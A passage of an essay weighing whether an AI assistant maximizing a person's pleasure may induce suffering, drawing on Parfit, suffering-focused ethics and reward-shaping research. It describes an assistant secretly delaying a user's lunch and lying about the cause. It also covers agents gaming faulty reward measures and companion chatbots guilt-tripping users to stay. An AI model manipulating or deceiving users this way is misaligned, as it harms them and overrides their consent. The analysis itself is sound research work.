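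Happy people also don't seem to depend on comparing the present with bad times. In two Israeli studies by Liberman and colleagues, the happiest students were no more likely than others to make such comparisons. In the American study they were slightly more likely to, with a correlation of 0.22. The American students' negative events were about equally bad whatever their level of happiness, so worse lows didn't explain why the happiest were happier. These correlations rely on self-reports, so they are only weak evidence that happiness doesn't require such comparisons.

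The claim that pleasure requires variation is harder to reject than the claim that it requires suffering. Even a cheerful person's day has better and worse hours, and nobody has observed a person whose pleasure never changed. The assistant may therefore have a reason to vary pleasures, but it can do this without causing suffering, for example by providing two different good lunches.

The claim can also be about knowledge. Perhaps a person who had never been in pain wouldn't understand what other people meant by pleasure, or would have no word for it. They might still feel it, just as someone who had seen only red things would still see red.

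### Changing how people adapt

So far the assistant has worked around adaptation, but it might be able to change adaptation itself. In the adapting-baseline model, halving the adaptation rate α from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the total pleasure from a permanent rise in consumption from 10 to 14, from 8 to 16. With α at 0, the person enjoys the full gain of 4 in every period, so there would be no lost pleasure for a period of low consumption to restore.

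Slowing adaptation to good things could, on its own, give the assistant a reason to cause lows. Suppose the loss weight is 2 and the baseline rises by 4 and then returns. If the baseline moves at a speed of 0.5 in both directions, the cycle yields 4 × (1/0.5 − 2/0.5) = −8. If the assistant slows only the upward speed, to 0.1, the cycle yields 4 × (1/0.1 − 2/0.5) = +24. Causing losses is now worthwhile because the person enjoys each improvement for a long time and gets over each loss quickly. To remove the reason for lows, the assistant has to stop the baseline from rising, or lower it without making the person feel the fall. Resetting it directly would remove the cycle's 16 units of displeasure and raise the gain from 24 to 40.

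The philosopher David Pearce proposes a more radical change in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with gradients of well-being, so that people's feelings would still rise and fall but always stay pleasant. If feelings today run from −10 to +10, for example, they might run from +70 to +100 instead.

This would remove the suffering, but the best schedule might still include lows. Suppose the assistant could raise every moment of the day by the same amount, enough to keep them all above zero. Every schedule's net total would rise equally, so a delayed lunch that was worth the wait before would still be worth it. The wait would be less pleasant rather than unpleasant. An agent that maximizes the gross total, however, would have no displeasure left to ignore, so its score would equal the net total. In the original lunch example,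 it would stop delaying lunch and serve it at noon.

The agent would remove lows from the schedule altogether only if it could hold pleasure at its maximum. Any low would then reduce the total, because no later pleasure could exceed that maximum to make up for it. Opiates can't keep pleasure at its maximum, because the pleasure they give shrinks with use.

One objection to lasting pleasure is that feelings would stop responding to events. Pain makes people pull a hand away from a stove, and Cameron has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled the burning. A person in constant bliss might see no reason to eat. This is a problem even for an agent that cares only about total pleasure, because someone who ignores hunger and injuries is likely to die sooner and feel less pleasure overall.

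Pearce's gradients are meant to answer this objection. If a burn lowered a person's feeling from 95 to 72, the drop could still prompt them to move their hand. It is unknown whether they would move it as fast as they would if they felt pain. Wanting and liking are partly separate, so a person might have a strong urge to avoid harm without feeling bad, but someone who still feels wonderful might also not bother. The gradients also preserve only the order of feelings, so a person at a friend's funeral would feel worse than usual but still very good. Many people would think this an inappropriate response to the death, even if it caused no practical harm.

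Whether premise 5 is true therefore depends on what the agent can do. It should schedule a low only if the best available plan with one produces more net pleasure than the best plan without one. An assistant that can only order meals has to compare a low with better everyday lunches, more variety and fewer rare feasts. If it can also talk to the person, it has to estimate how much a real low would add once they have remembered or imagined one. If it can safely stop adaptation, or hold pleasure at its maximum, it has no reason to schedule lows.

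## Whether a higher total would justify the induced low

Suppose the assistant has done its sums correctly and a low beats every alternative. Delaying lunch costs the person 5 units of pleasure while they wait and adds 8 to the meal, and nothing gentler would give them as much as this net gain of 3. Should the assistant then delay lunch? A hedonist can argue that it should:

1. Only pleasure and displeasure matter in themselves.
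2. We can add them up within one person's life, and enough pleasure outweighs any displeasure.
3. The person who suffers the low also enjoys what follows, so the gain repays the loss.
4. The low gives this person a higher total than any alternative.

Therefore the agent should induce the low.

Premise 4 is true by assumption here. Because of premise 3, the argument avoids the common complaint that utilitarianism sacrifices some people for the benefit of others. Parfit observes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that most of us accept maximizing when an act affects only one person. We don't think someone should have fewer happy days so that the happy days are spread more fairly over their life. We also think a doctor is right to give an unconscious patient the operation that causes the least total suffering, even if all of it comes in one period.

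The doctor, however, causes suffering to prevent more suffering, while the assistant causes it to produce extra pleasure. *Wrongful life lawsuits*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, presents two cases based on an article by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. In one, I break your arm while pulling you out of a burning car. In the other, I break it so that you can have time off work and an insurance payment. People are much more willing to hold me liable in the second case, even if you end up better off. So the doctor example doesn't show that we would accept the delayed lunch.

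### Can pleasure outweigh suffering?

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord quotes Karl Popper's denial that pleasure can outweigh pain. Popper adds that there is a moral call to help people who are suffering, but no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. This view would undercut the assistant's whole project of maximizing pleasure, although Popper later explained that he meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

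Other philosophers defend suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to reducing suffering. In its strictest form, no amount of happiness can outweigh even the mildest suffering. Ord objects that we would then have to give up everything good in a near-perfect world to spare one person a thorn prick, even if that person thought smelling the rose was worth it. But Knutsson and Vinding write that the main concern is usually severe suffering, not discomfort. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, from the Foundational Research Institute, argues for example that nothing can counterbalance suffering as bad as torture.

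Ord argues against the strict form by pointing to ordinary trades. People go to the gym, work hard to afford nicer food, and sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Some watch the end of a film while very hungry, which is almost the delayed lunch. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering replies that many such trades exchange one suffering for another, since exercise can prevent illness and stress. That reply is fair for the gym but less convincing for the film. These trades are good evidence that pleasure can outweigh mild discomfort, but they don't show that it can outweigh agony, or that one person may make the trade for another.

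Ord also argues against any threshold beyond which pleasure can't outweigh suffering. Suffering can be placed on a scale from agony down to a pinprick, in barely detectable steps. If enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick but no amount can outweigh agony, then somewhere on the scale enough happiness can outweigh one level of suffering but no amount can outweigh the next, almost identical level. Ord considers placing the break elsewhere, such as in the number of people suffering, and finds that unintuitive too. If no pleasure outweighs agony, it is also hard to see how a pleasure could justify even a tiny added chance of agony, yet people accept such a chance whenever they drive to a restaurant.

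Reducing Suffering puts the threshold at the point where someone suffers so badly that they wish they had never been born. A person's attitude can change suddenly even if their pain increases gradually, which helps explain why the threshold would be sharp. But this threshold depends on what the sufferer accepts, whereas a strict hedonist counts only how the suffering feels.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* argues that we can't assume pleasure can always outweigh suffering. This seems right, since ordinary trade-offs are weak evidence about extreme cases. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument that no amount of well-being can compensate for some depths of suffering. That argument compares whole populations, so it doesn't directly settle what one person's later pleasure can outweigh.

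A moderate threshold permits the delayed lunch, because two hours of hunger is far less bad than torture. It would rule out the severe lows that would raise the total under range-frequency theory.

A weaker view has no threshold but gives suffering extra moral weight. In the lunch example, the delay stops being worthwhile once a unit of displeasure counts more than 1.6 times as much as a unit of pleasure. This moral weight is separate from the loss weight, which the 5 units already include. Ord argues that if the units measure how much each feeling contributes to the person's own well-being, the extra weight makes some trades wrong even though they leave the person better off and affect nobody else.

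Tranquilism, which *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ* associates with Buddhism and Epicurus, denies that the better meal is a gain. On this view, a state free of suffering can't be improved, and pleasure is useful only for things like taking our minds off suffering. Inducing a low for the sake of pleasure would then always be a mistake. But tranquilism also implies that enjoying a delicious lunch is no better in itself than feeling nothing in particular, and few people enjoying one will believe that.

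### Does a later gain repay an earlier loss?

Parfit distinguishes compensating for a burden from outweighing it. A benefit to a stranger can't compensate me for my suffering, and he thinks nobody can deny this. Utilitarians can still hold that the stranger's benefit outweighs my suffering, meaning that it is right to provide the benefit even though I suffer for it. Premise 3 requires compensation, which normally depends on the same person having both the loss and the gain.

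Parfit (1973) argues that being the same person over time involves less than we tend to think, because it consists only of physical and psychological continuity. He uses "connectedness" for direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a character trait. Some of these links weaken over a lifetime.

Parfit imagines that we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child for the sake of a greater benefit, either to the same child in adult life or to someone else, such as a younger brother. Most people think the hardship is at least not unfair if the child benefits later. But if the child has few psychological connections to the adult they will become, the two cases are more alike. Parfit suggests that we might then require the adult's benefit to be much greater than the child's burden.

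The delayed lunch hardly raises this problem, because at two o'clock the person still remembers being hungry at one and has the same plans and character. An agent that gave a child ten years of cold rooms and dull food so that the adult would enjoy comfort more would have a much weaker claim to have compensated the person who suffered.

Parfit also considers a more extreme claim, that a benefit can compensate only for a burden felt at the same time, as when a sublime view makes up for the freezing wind on a climber's face. The pleasure after a sauna would then not make up for the pain inside it, even a minute later. Parfit thinks people can reasonably accept or reject this claim. It implies that an athlete's win never compensates for the training, which seems a good reason to reject it.

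The hedonist could instead give up premise 3 and require only that the later pleasure outweigh the earlier displeasure, whoever felt them. But then the assistant would be equally justified in starving a neighbour to improve the person's lunch, if the amounts of pleasure and displeasure were the same. The hedonist could no longer defend the low by pointing out that the person who suffers is the one who benefits.

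### Three lows with the same total

Suppose three people each lose 5 units and then gain 8, counting everything they feel, including any worry, pride or resentment. One sits in a painfully hot sauna. Another decides in the morning to fast until six and tells the assistant to refuse any request for food before then. The third goes hungry because the assistant has secretly told the café to deliver late.

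| | Sauna | Fast | Secret hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net total | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Agreed beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can call it off | At any moment | Only if the assistant gives in | Doesn't know there is anything to call off |

A hedonist has to treat the three cases as equally good, but most people would object to the secret hunger and not to the sauna. *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent* (Meacham, 2022) gives a converse example, in which a parent works overtime to buy a child a birthday present and loses more than the child gains. Standard utilitarianism forbids this, even though the parent has chosen the loss and nobody else bears it. Adding up pleasure can therefore forbid a sacrifice that someone freely makes, as well as require one that nobody has agreed to.

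The bather consents throughout, and staying is some evidence that the heat is bearable. The fast is a harder case. If the person asks for food at four o'clock, should the assistant still follow the morning's instruction?

Parfit discusses someone who asks a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. The friend can rightly refuse later because addiction clouds judgement. Odysseus, tied to the mast while the Sirens sang, is a similar case. But when nothing clouds a person's judgement, most of us think they can release others from a promise made to them, whatever the promise said. Similarly, troops should obey a general's latest order even if an earlier one told them to ignore any change. Ordinary hunger doesn't cloud judgement the way the Sirens' song did, so if the person has simply changed their mind about the fast, the assistant should bring the food.

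Reducing Suffering gives even more authority to the sufferer's view at the time. In its example, someone agrees to ten minutes of excruciating pain for a later reward. They still accept the deal for nine and a half minutes, but in the worst half-minute terror overwhelms them and they wish they had never agreed. Under the essay's strict rule, that half-minute counts against the deal. On Parfit's account, the terror might instead be a reason to discount the change of mind. The two approaches disagree most about severe pain, because that is when judgement is least reliable and forcing someone to continue is most cruel. The strict rule seems odd in milder cases, because a moment's regret on a steep hill would count against a day's walk that the walker is glad to have taken. The essay prefers a weaker rule for brief, less severe regret.

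The third person hasn't agreed to anything. Parfit defends some paternalism, but his defence doesn't cover overruling this person for their own good, because it concerns great imprudence. He argues that great imprudence is morally wrong, since we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, and that others may use coercion to prevent it. His example is a boy who takes up smoking and risks a painful early death. Someone who eats at noon gives up 3 units of pleasure, which isn't a great harm to anybody.

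The assistant might answer that the person would have agreed if asked. Parfit tests whether a benefit is greater than a burden by asking whether people would choose to have both, with the burden first, or neither. If the assistant is confident that the person would agree, it could ask. Knowing about the delay might spoil the effect, but the person could still give general permission in advance for occasional surprises, as people do when they say they would enjoy a surprise party.

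### If the person never finds out

The assistant tells the third person that the courier is stuck in traffic. They believe it, enjoy the late lunch and thank the assistant for sorting it out. If they never learn the truth, what has gone wrong?

A hedonist has to say that nothing has gone wrong for this person, because the lie changed nothing they felt beyond the 5 and the 8. Parfit describes two other kinds of theory about what makes a life go well. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is best for people to get what they want, and most people want not to be manipulated. The assistant frustrates that desire whether or not the person knows it. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for us whatever we want, and Parfit's examples of bad things include being deceived and losing liberty or dignity.

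Secrecy isn't always wrong on these theories. Parfit points out that they all count pleasure as part of what makes a life go well, so a large enough pleasure might make up for a small deception. The theories also don't specify how much a deception subtracts from 3 units of pleasure. But they explain how a person can be worse off without feeling worse. The lie prevents the person from refusing the delay and leads them to credit the assistant with ending a hunger it caused.

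### What the hedonist can reply

Hedonists can condemn most secret lows without giving up hedonism, partly because the agent may miscalculate the total pleasure. Parfit mentions the familiar objection to paternalism that outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake for someone else. In the lunch example, overestimating the meal's extra pleasure by 3 units eliminates the gain, and the evidence on relief and contrast is far less precise than that. Someone who doesn't know about the experiment also can't correct such errors the way a person in a sauna can by leaving.

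Another reason is that if the person finds out, they may doubt every late delivery and every piece of bad news from then on. Suppose discovery would reduce their total pleasure by 300 units. A 1 percent chance of discovery would then cancel the gain of 3 units. The assistant will probably repeat a trick that works, which makes discovery more likely.

Trying to maximize pleasure can reduce it. Rabinowicz (2016) summarizes Parfit's argument that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, is indirectly self-defeating. People who are always trying to produce the best outcome tend to be bad at close relationships, and so lose much of what makes outcomes good. Similarly, someone might be happier with an assistant that never manipulates them than with one that calculates every day whether to manipulate them. A hedonist could therefore support a firm rule against secretly inducing lows.

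These replies probably settle most real cases, but they all depend on the agent making errors, getting caught or damaging a relationship. If an agent could measure feelings accurately and hide what it did, the hedonist would have less reason to object to it, although many people would find it more disturbing. If it were certain that the total would be higher and that it would never be found out, the hedonist would have to approve of the secret hunger. It may be true that such certainty is impossible and that our intuitions about imaginary cases are unreliable, but neither point identifies anything wrong with the secret hunger itself.

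### Suffering and being managed

The objection to suffering and the objection to being managed can each apply without the other. Someone who thinks no pleasure can outweigh agony will object to an agonizing sauna even if the bather chose it. The objection to being managed applies even when nobody suffers. Suppose the assistant pretends that the bakery is closed so that tomorrow's cake will taste better, and the person spends a pleasant afternoon without thinking about cake. The assistant has still lied and made a decision that was the person's to make.

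Making the hunger milder, or making every low slightly pleasant, weakens the objection to suffering but leaves the plan secret. Asking permission removes the secrecy, but the hunger feels just as bad unless knowing about the plan makes it easier to bear. For a two-hour wait, the objection to being managed is more serious than the objection to suffering, because most people willingly put up with that much hunger for a good enough reason. For severe pain, even full agreement beforehand may not justify the plan, since the person may desperately want to stop once the pain has begun.

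## Induced suffering as a failure of an AI system's objective

When the assistant secretly delayed lunch, the person's total pleasure increased. An AI system could also cause hunger because doing so raises its score, even though the person ends up no better off. Both failures look like a late lunch, but engineers would have to fix them differently.

An AI system's objective can lead it to induce suffering in two ways. In the first, the system maximizes the person's true net total of pleasure, as its designers asked, but causes lows that the designers never wanted. In the second, the system's score counts improvement and leaves out the harm that came before it. Measuring feelings more accurately fixes only the second problem, and in the first case it may even help the system choose more effective lows.

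### A mood of 6

Suppose someone's mood is 6 out of 10, and the assistant could raise it to 7 by playing music they like, which would score 1 point. If it first lowers the mood to 3 and the scoring starts there, reaching 7 scores 4 points. If the scoring covers the whole episode, the fall counts as −3 and both approaches score 1.

Scoring can unintentionally start too late to count the suffering a system causes. A wellbeing app might ask users to rate their mood when they open it and again when they close it, and use the difference as its score. That score wouldn't count any drop in mood caused by notifications sent between sessions. If worrying notifications made people open the app in a worse mood, their mood would have more room to improve before they closed it. A developer who kept whichever version scored best could then choose the one that worries users, even though neither the developer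 nor the app had planned this.

The table compares several scores over three hours. On the direct route, the person's mood is 7 in every hour. On the other route, it is 3 for the first two hours and 7 in the third.

| What the score counts | Straight to 7 | Down to 3, then up to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises only | 1 | 4 |
| The size of every change, up or down | 1 | 7 |
| Rises minus falls | 1 | 1 |
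| Mood in each hour, added up | 21 | 13 |

If the score subtracts falls in mood, the assistant no longer gains from the low, but it is indifferent between the two routes. The person could spend a week at 3 and the score would still be 1. If the music worked even slightly better after the low and raised the mood to 7.1, the assistant would choose the low for an extra 0.1. If the score were the sum of the hourly moods, the direct route would still be ahead, by 21 to 13.1.

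The second row represents a system whose score depends on how strongly people react. Gershman describes a similar problem for agents that choose their own goals. They may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states if they pursue both good and bad surprises, but pursuing only good surprises steers them away from those states.

An assistant that maximizes the sum of a person's moods could still choose some lows. If two hours at 3 instead of 7 then lifted the person to 9 by contrast, the low would lose 8 units and the lift would gain 2 an hour. The assistant would choose the low whenever the lift lasted more than four hours. This would be a case of an unwanted goal, because the score would be measuring what it was meant to measure.

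### The robot that brings in dirt

AI researchers have known about faulty measures for decades. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) discuss a vacuuming agent scored by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. If the floor starts with one kilo of dirt and the agent brings in five more, it scores 6 instead of 1, but the floor ends up no cleaner.

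The designer wants to measure how clean the floor is, but Russell and Norvig point out that this is harder than weighing dirt. Similarly, finding out how someone felt all day is harder than asking whether they feel better now.

Russell and Norvig define an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever it expects will maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The robot that brings in dirt meets this definition, so the fault is in the measure. Making the agent more careful wouldn't necessarily help. Russell and Norvig argue that a rational agent looks before it crosses a busy road, because looking improves its expected performance. But if the measure leaves out the hours before a session, checking whether the person suffered during those hours doesn't improve expected performance, so the agent has no reason to check.

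They also recommend scoring agents over the long run, because scoring only the first hour of the day would reward agents that start fast and then do little.

### The bicycle that goes in circles

A faulty measure caused trouble in an experiment that didn't involve any person's feelings. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

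Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for heading toward the goal but did not penalize it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, it earned rewards while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away.

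Klassen works through a simpler version. The agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward therefore gives 2 points and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back again earns 1 point, so after a hundred repetitions the agent has earned the same 100 points it would get for reaching the goal, and it has no reason to stop. An assistant that earned points for every improvement in a person's mood, and lost none when the mood fell, could likewise keep earning points by repeatedly lowering and raising that mood.

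### Why falls have to count

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which progress rewards are safe to add. The designer gives each state of the world a number, Φ, called its potential, such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. Moving from one state to the next then earns

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to this one. Ng and colleagues prove that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are best, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. They also prove that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. They trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that don't have this form.

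Adding up the extra rewards over time shows why the theorem holds. If Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the potentials of successive states, the discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

Every potential after the first appears twice, once added and once subtracted with the same weight, so it cancels. The extra rewards are therefore path independent again, adding the same amount to every plan that starts from the same state, so they can't change which plan is best.

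In the bicycle example, Klassen gives the places along the route potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, the usual penalty for two steps. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a simulated navigation task, also rewards an agent for moving closer to a target and subtracts reward for moving away, so its distance reward for a full circle is zero.

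The discount factor in the theorem's formula affects how it scores different routes to the same mood. Suppose mood is the potential and γ is 0.9. Going from 6 to 7 and staying there gives 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.33. Going from 6 to 3 and then to 7 gives −3.3 + 0.9 × 3.3, which is also −0.33. If the designer scored plain changes in mood and discounted those, the direct route would earn 1 and the route through the low would earn −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6, because the fall comes before the recovery and is discounted less. The theorem's formula removes this preference for the direct route, along with the reward for going in circles.

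The theorem doesn't establish whether the original reward was a good one. If the original reward is the person's true net total of pleasure and a low increases that total, the agent still chooses the low. If there is no other reward, all plans score equally.

The total of −Φ₀ is the same for every plan only if the agent can't affect the state in which scoring begins. If the wellbeing app's notifications lower the user's mood from 6 to 3 before a session, the total rises from −6 to −3, and the app gains the same 3-point advantage it had in the mood example.

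Without discounting, every way of ending the day must also have the same potential, say zero. A rise in mood from 6 to 7 then gives the assistant 1 during the day and −7 at the end, while a drop to 3 followed by a rise to 7 gives −3, 4 and −7. Both add up to −6. If the final mood kept its own potential, the assistant would get extra reward for creating an artificial high at one minute to midnight.

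### Recommenders whose users adapt

Recommendation software is more like the assistant than a bicycle is, because it serves the same person repeatedly and learns from their reactions. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) simulates both recommenders and their users, whose tastes change in response to what they see. Each simulated user gives higher ratings to items that match their current taste, with some random variation.

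Curmei and colleagues modelled three ways that tastes might change:

- Mere exposure moves a user's taste toward whatever the recommender has just shown them.
- Operant conditioning moves it toward items that were better than expected and away from items that were worse. The expectation is an average of past ratings, with more weight on recent ones.
- Hedonic adaptation moves it back toward a fixed baseline taste, whatever the recommender shows.

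Despite its name, their hedonic adaptation model gives a recommender no reason to cause lows, because the baseline never moves. Operant conditioning is more like the adapting baselines of the earlier models, since the expectation follows experience. (The printed formula for surprise has its sign the wrong way round, but the description is clear.)

Operant conditioning also produced lows. In one simulation, the recommender always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. At first, the item was better than expected, so the user came to like it more and the recommender showed it again. The user's expectations rose until the item no longer exceeded them. A small random disappointment then turned the user against it. Ratings fell faster than expectations, each disappointment made the next one worse, and the user ended up with almost no preferences. Once expectations had fallen far enough,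 another item could exceed them, and the cycle began again.

The recommender picked the best item at each step without planning ahead, so it did not choose these lows for the sake of the recovery. Among recommenders that made more varied choices, those that favoured high ratings more strongly produced larger and quicker swings. The main patterns also appeared when the recommender had exact information about the user's taste, so poor predictions didn't cause them. They may still come from the model itself. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such oscillations in the psychological research they reviewed, and say it is particularly important to test the model on data from a real recommender, which they did not do.

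They also give an example in which a designer who looked only at ratings and variety would choose a recommender that manipulates people. Under mere exposure, they compared a standard recommender with a "persistent" one that showed only items in the direction the user's taste had recently been moving. The persistent recommender did better on both the average rating and the variety of items consumed, even though it was designed to withhold many items and push the user's taste along. It did worse with users whose tastes never changed.

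None of the simulated recommenders planned a whole schedule to maximize a total. A recommender that did might hold back its best items so that ratings kept slightly exceeding expectations, much like the rising schedules that suit an adapting baseline. When enjoyment fades quickly and there are many alternatives, it could also take the gentler option of switching items to restore enjoyment. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and there are millions of other songs a recommender could play.

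### Distress, engagement and scheduling

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, could cause distress for reasons other than making later pleasure feel better by contrast. Suppose a user says goodbye and the chatbot answers that it will be lonely, or hints at a secret it will share only if the user stays. The user feels guilty or afraid of missing out and talks for another ten minutes. If the chatbot's training rewarded longer conversations, that reward explains its behavior. This isn't scheduling distress to increase pleasure, because the guilt doesn't have to make anything feel better later. The distress also comes as the user is leaving, which is a poor time for it if the aim is to make the rest of the conversation more enjoyable.

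Researchers could test for each of these separately. To test whether the messages cause distress, they could randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without them and record how people feel for the rest of the day. To test the engagement explanation, they could retrain the chatbot without any reward for longer conversations and see whether the messages disappear. Scheduling for pleasure is easiest to test with simulated users. If researchers switch off adaptation, contrast and relief in those users, lows no longer lead to extra pleasure. A system that causes lows to increase pleasure should then stop, while one that causes lows in order to prolong conversations should continue.

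Users' ratings can cause a similar problem. Many chatbots learn from people's ratings of their responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Henry and colleagues note that such methods rate single actions as good or bad without limiting how often the system repeats them. Suppose someone asks about a mole on their arm. The assistant mentions cancer, and two messages later explains that it is very unlikely. The person is relieved and rates the last message highly. If that rating is higher than a calm answer would have received, training could favour frightening people first, because the rating doesn't reflect the fear the first message caused.

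The examples above don't establish that any real system schedules lows to give people more pleasure. The cleaning robot is hypothetical, the bicycle agent had no users, and the bored users were simulated.

### Remedies and how they fail

Adding up how people feel at every moment solves the mood problem only if the system can measure those feelings, and usually it has to ask people to rate them. In the experiment on painful heat, volunteers rated the same heat as slightly pleasant when they had feared something worse. They probably did feel better, but in other cases contrast may change only the rating and not the feeling.

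Suppose someone feels 6 for six hours and rates each hour 6. If the assistant makes the first hour a 3, the person feels 6 again for the other five hours but rates each of them 7, because the ratings partly reflect improvement as well as how good each hour feels. Their true total falls from 36 to 33, while the total of their ratings rises from 36 to 38.

A score for a whole episode has to cover everything the system affects, before and after the moment it is trying to improve. An assistant that runs someone's life for years might have to be scored over years at a time, and it would have to wait that long to learn from its mistakes. Potential-based rewards help with the delay by providing feedback every hour without changing which long-term plan is best, as long as the underlying score is right.

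The designer could set a floor by forbidding the assistant to let anyone's mood fall below 5. Under the faulty score, which starts measuring too late to count the drop, the assistant would still lower the mood from 6 to 5 before raising it to 7, and earn 2 instead of 1. The floor limits how far the mood can fall, but it doesn't limit how long the person stays at 5 or remove the incentive to lower the mood.

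A strict floor that requires every moment to stay above 5 causes its own problems. Someone whose mother has just died may be at 2 through no fault of the assistant, and the assistant would then have a reason to sedate them or to hide the news. It would also have to cancel a dental appointment that would prevent much worse pain. If the floor applies only to lows that the assistant causes, the designer has to define what counts as causing one.

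If an assistant is banned from causing harm, what counts as harm depends on what each outcome is compared with. A late lunch may not be a harm compared with having no assistant, because nobody else would have ordered it. But if the comparison is with the best the assistant could do, every ordinary lunch is a harm. Comparing each lunch with what the person usually gets seems more sensible, but the assistant can change what is usual. If it makes lunch 1 percent worse each day, lunch is only half as good after ten weeks, although no day was much worse than the one before. The assistant could then restore the original lunch in one day.

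The ban also has to cover omissions. An assistant that is forbidden to delay a delivery could still choose a café that is often late, or fail to mention that the person has forgotten breakfast. But if the ban requires the assistant to prevent every low it can, the assistant will interfere with people who want to fast or take a cold swim.

Requiring the person's consent would allow the sauna and prevent the secret hunger. It guards against both failures because it doesn't require the assistant to measure pleasure correctly, and it lets a person refuse a low even if that low would raise their total. But the assistant can influence the answer. It might ask about delaying lunch straight after a large breakfast, when going without sounds easy, or it could keep asking. If the person has a 10 percent chance of agreeing each time, independently of earlier answers, there is a 65 percent chance that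 they will agree at least once in ten requests.

Consent therefore needs limits on when and how often the assistant can ask, and an easy way to stop the low once it has started. With those safeguards, it is the most promising of these remedies for mild lows. It is less reliable for severe ones, since someone in great pain may not be able to ask the assistant to stop.

An assistant that may cause only one low a week has a reason to make that low severe or long. If it scores only the relief of hunger, as in the model where drive grows with the square of the gap, one long fast scores higher than two short ones. Under range-frequency theory, too, the assistant would do best to make lows rare and terrible. A limit on frequency therefore has to be combined with limits on how bad each low is and how long it lasts.

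### Could HALO recommend a repeated pain?

Henry and colleagues propose a more elaborate limit on frequency called HALO (Hormetic ALignment via Opponent processes). Something is hormetic if it is beneficial in small doses and harmful in large ones. HALO uses opponent-process theory to estimate when repeating an action stops being beneficial.

An AI system that uses HALO keeps a database of behaviours, with settings that describe the immediate feeling each one causes and the opposite reaction that follows. When the system considers a new action, it bases the settings on those of similar behaviours in the database. If it finds none, it asks a person. It then simulates the action at different frequencies or amounts to find the level that gives the most total pleasure and the limit beyond which the action does more harm than good. It chooses the action with the best combination of the two, carries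 it out and starts again.

The paper's main example is making paperclips, after the thought experiment in which an AI system turns the whole world into them. An office of ten people needs about one paperclip an hour, or 0.015 a minute. Henry and colleagues adjusted one setting until that rate was the best in the simulation, and the limit was then about 0.025 a minute, or 1.5 an hour. For a single batch, they adjusted it so that five paperclips were best, and the limit was about 12.

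The paperclip settings encode a decision that people had already made about how many were needed, rather than measurements of how office workers feel about paperclips. HALO's contribution is to extend such decisions to similar behaviours. Henry and colleagues suggest that real settings could come from brain scans and from studies that repeatedly ask people how they feel during ordinary life.

HALO was designed for actions that feel good at first and bad later, but its calculation could also favour painful actions. It calculates the value of doing something once by adding up all the feelings the action causes over the simulated period, including the after-reaction. If an action causes pain followed by a larger amount of relief, the sum is positive and the action looks worth repeating.

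In the earlier sauna example, a first visit gave −25 and a regular bather's visit gave +20. So HALO's recommendation depends on whose feelings are in the database. If the settings came from regular bathers, the system could send a beginner to a sauna that would make them feel worse overall. Because HALO bases new settings on similar behaviours, it might make the same mistake with ice baths.

If the settings came from beginners, HALO would reject the sauna. Henry and colleagues assume that if doing something once lowers total pleasure, doing it more often will lower it further. This rules out pains that produce a net gain only after many repetitions. The assumption doesn't fit opponent-process theory, in which the after-reaction can grow until it outweighs the pain. In the earlier example where the after-reaction grew with frequency, the pain raised total pleasure only at six repetitions a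 day. An agent that followed those numbers would need a minimum frequency, because a maximum would keep the person in the range where the pain reduces total pleasure.

Henry and colleagues suggest two safeguards that might help. The first is to track several emotions separately and apply the strictest limit. If pain had its own limit of zero, no amount of later relief could justify a painful sauna, but the same rule would forbid dental treatment and hard exercise. The second is to limit each behaviour, but this doesn't restrict their combined effect. An assistant could cause hunger on Monday, cold on Tuesday and worry on Wednesday without repeating anything too often. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours can interact and that agents would need to analyse them together.

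The other safeguard is to set the first limit well below the calculated one and raise it as people come to trust the system. This makes sense for pleasures that become harmful when repeated too often, but it could do harm when a pain becomes worthwhile only with practice. In the earlier example of daily saunas, the running total became positive at the seventeenth session. A system that limited the person to five sessions would leave them 25 units worse off than if they had never started.
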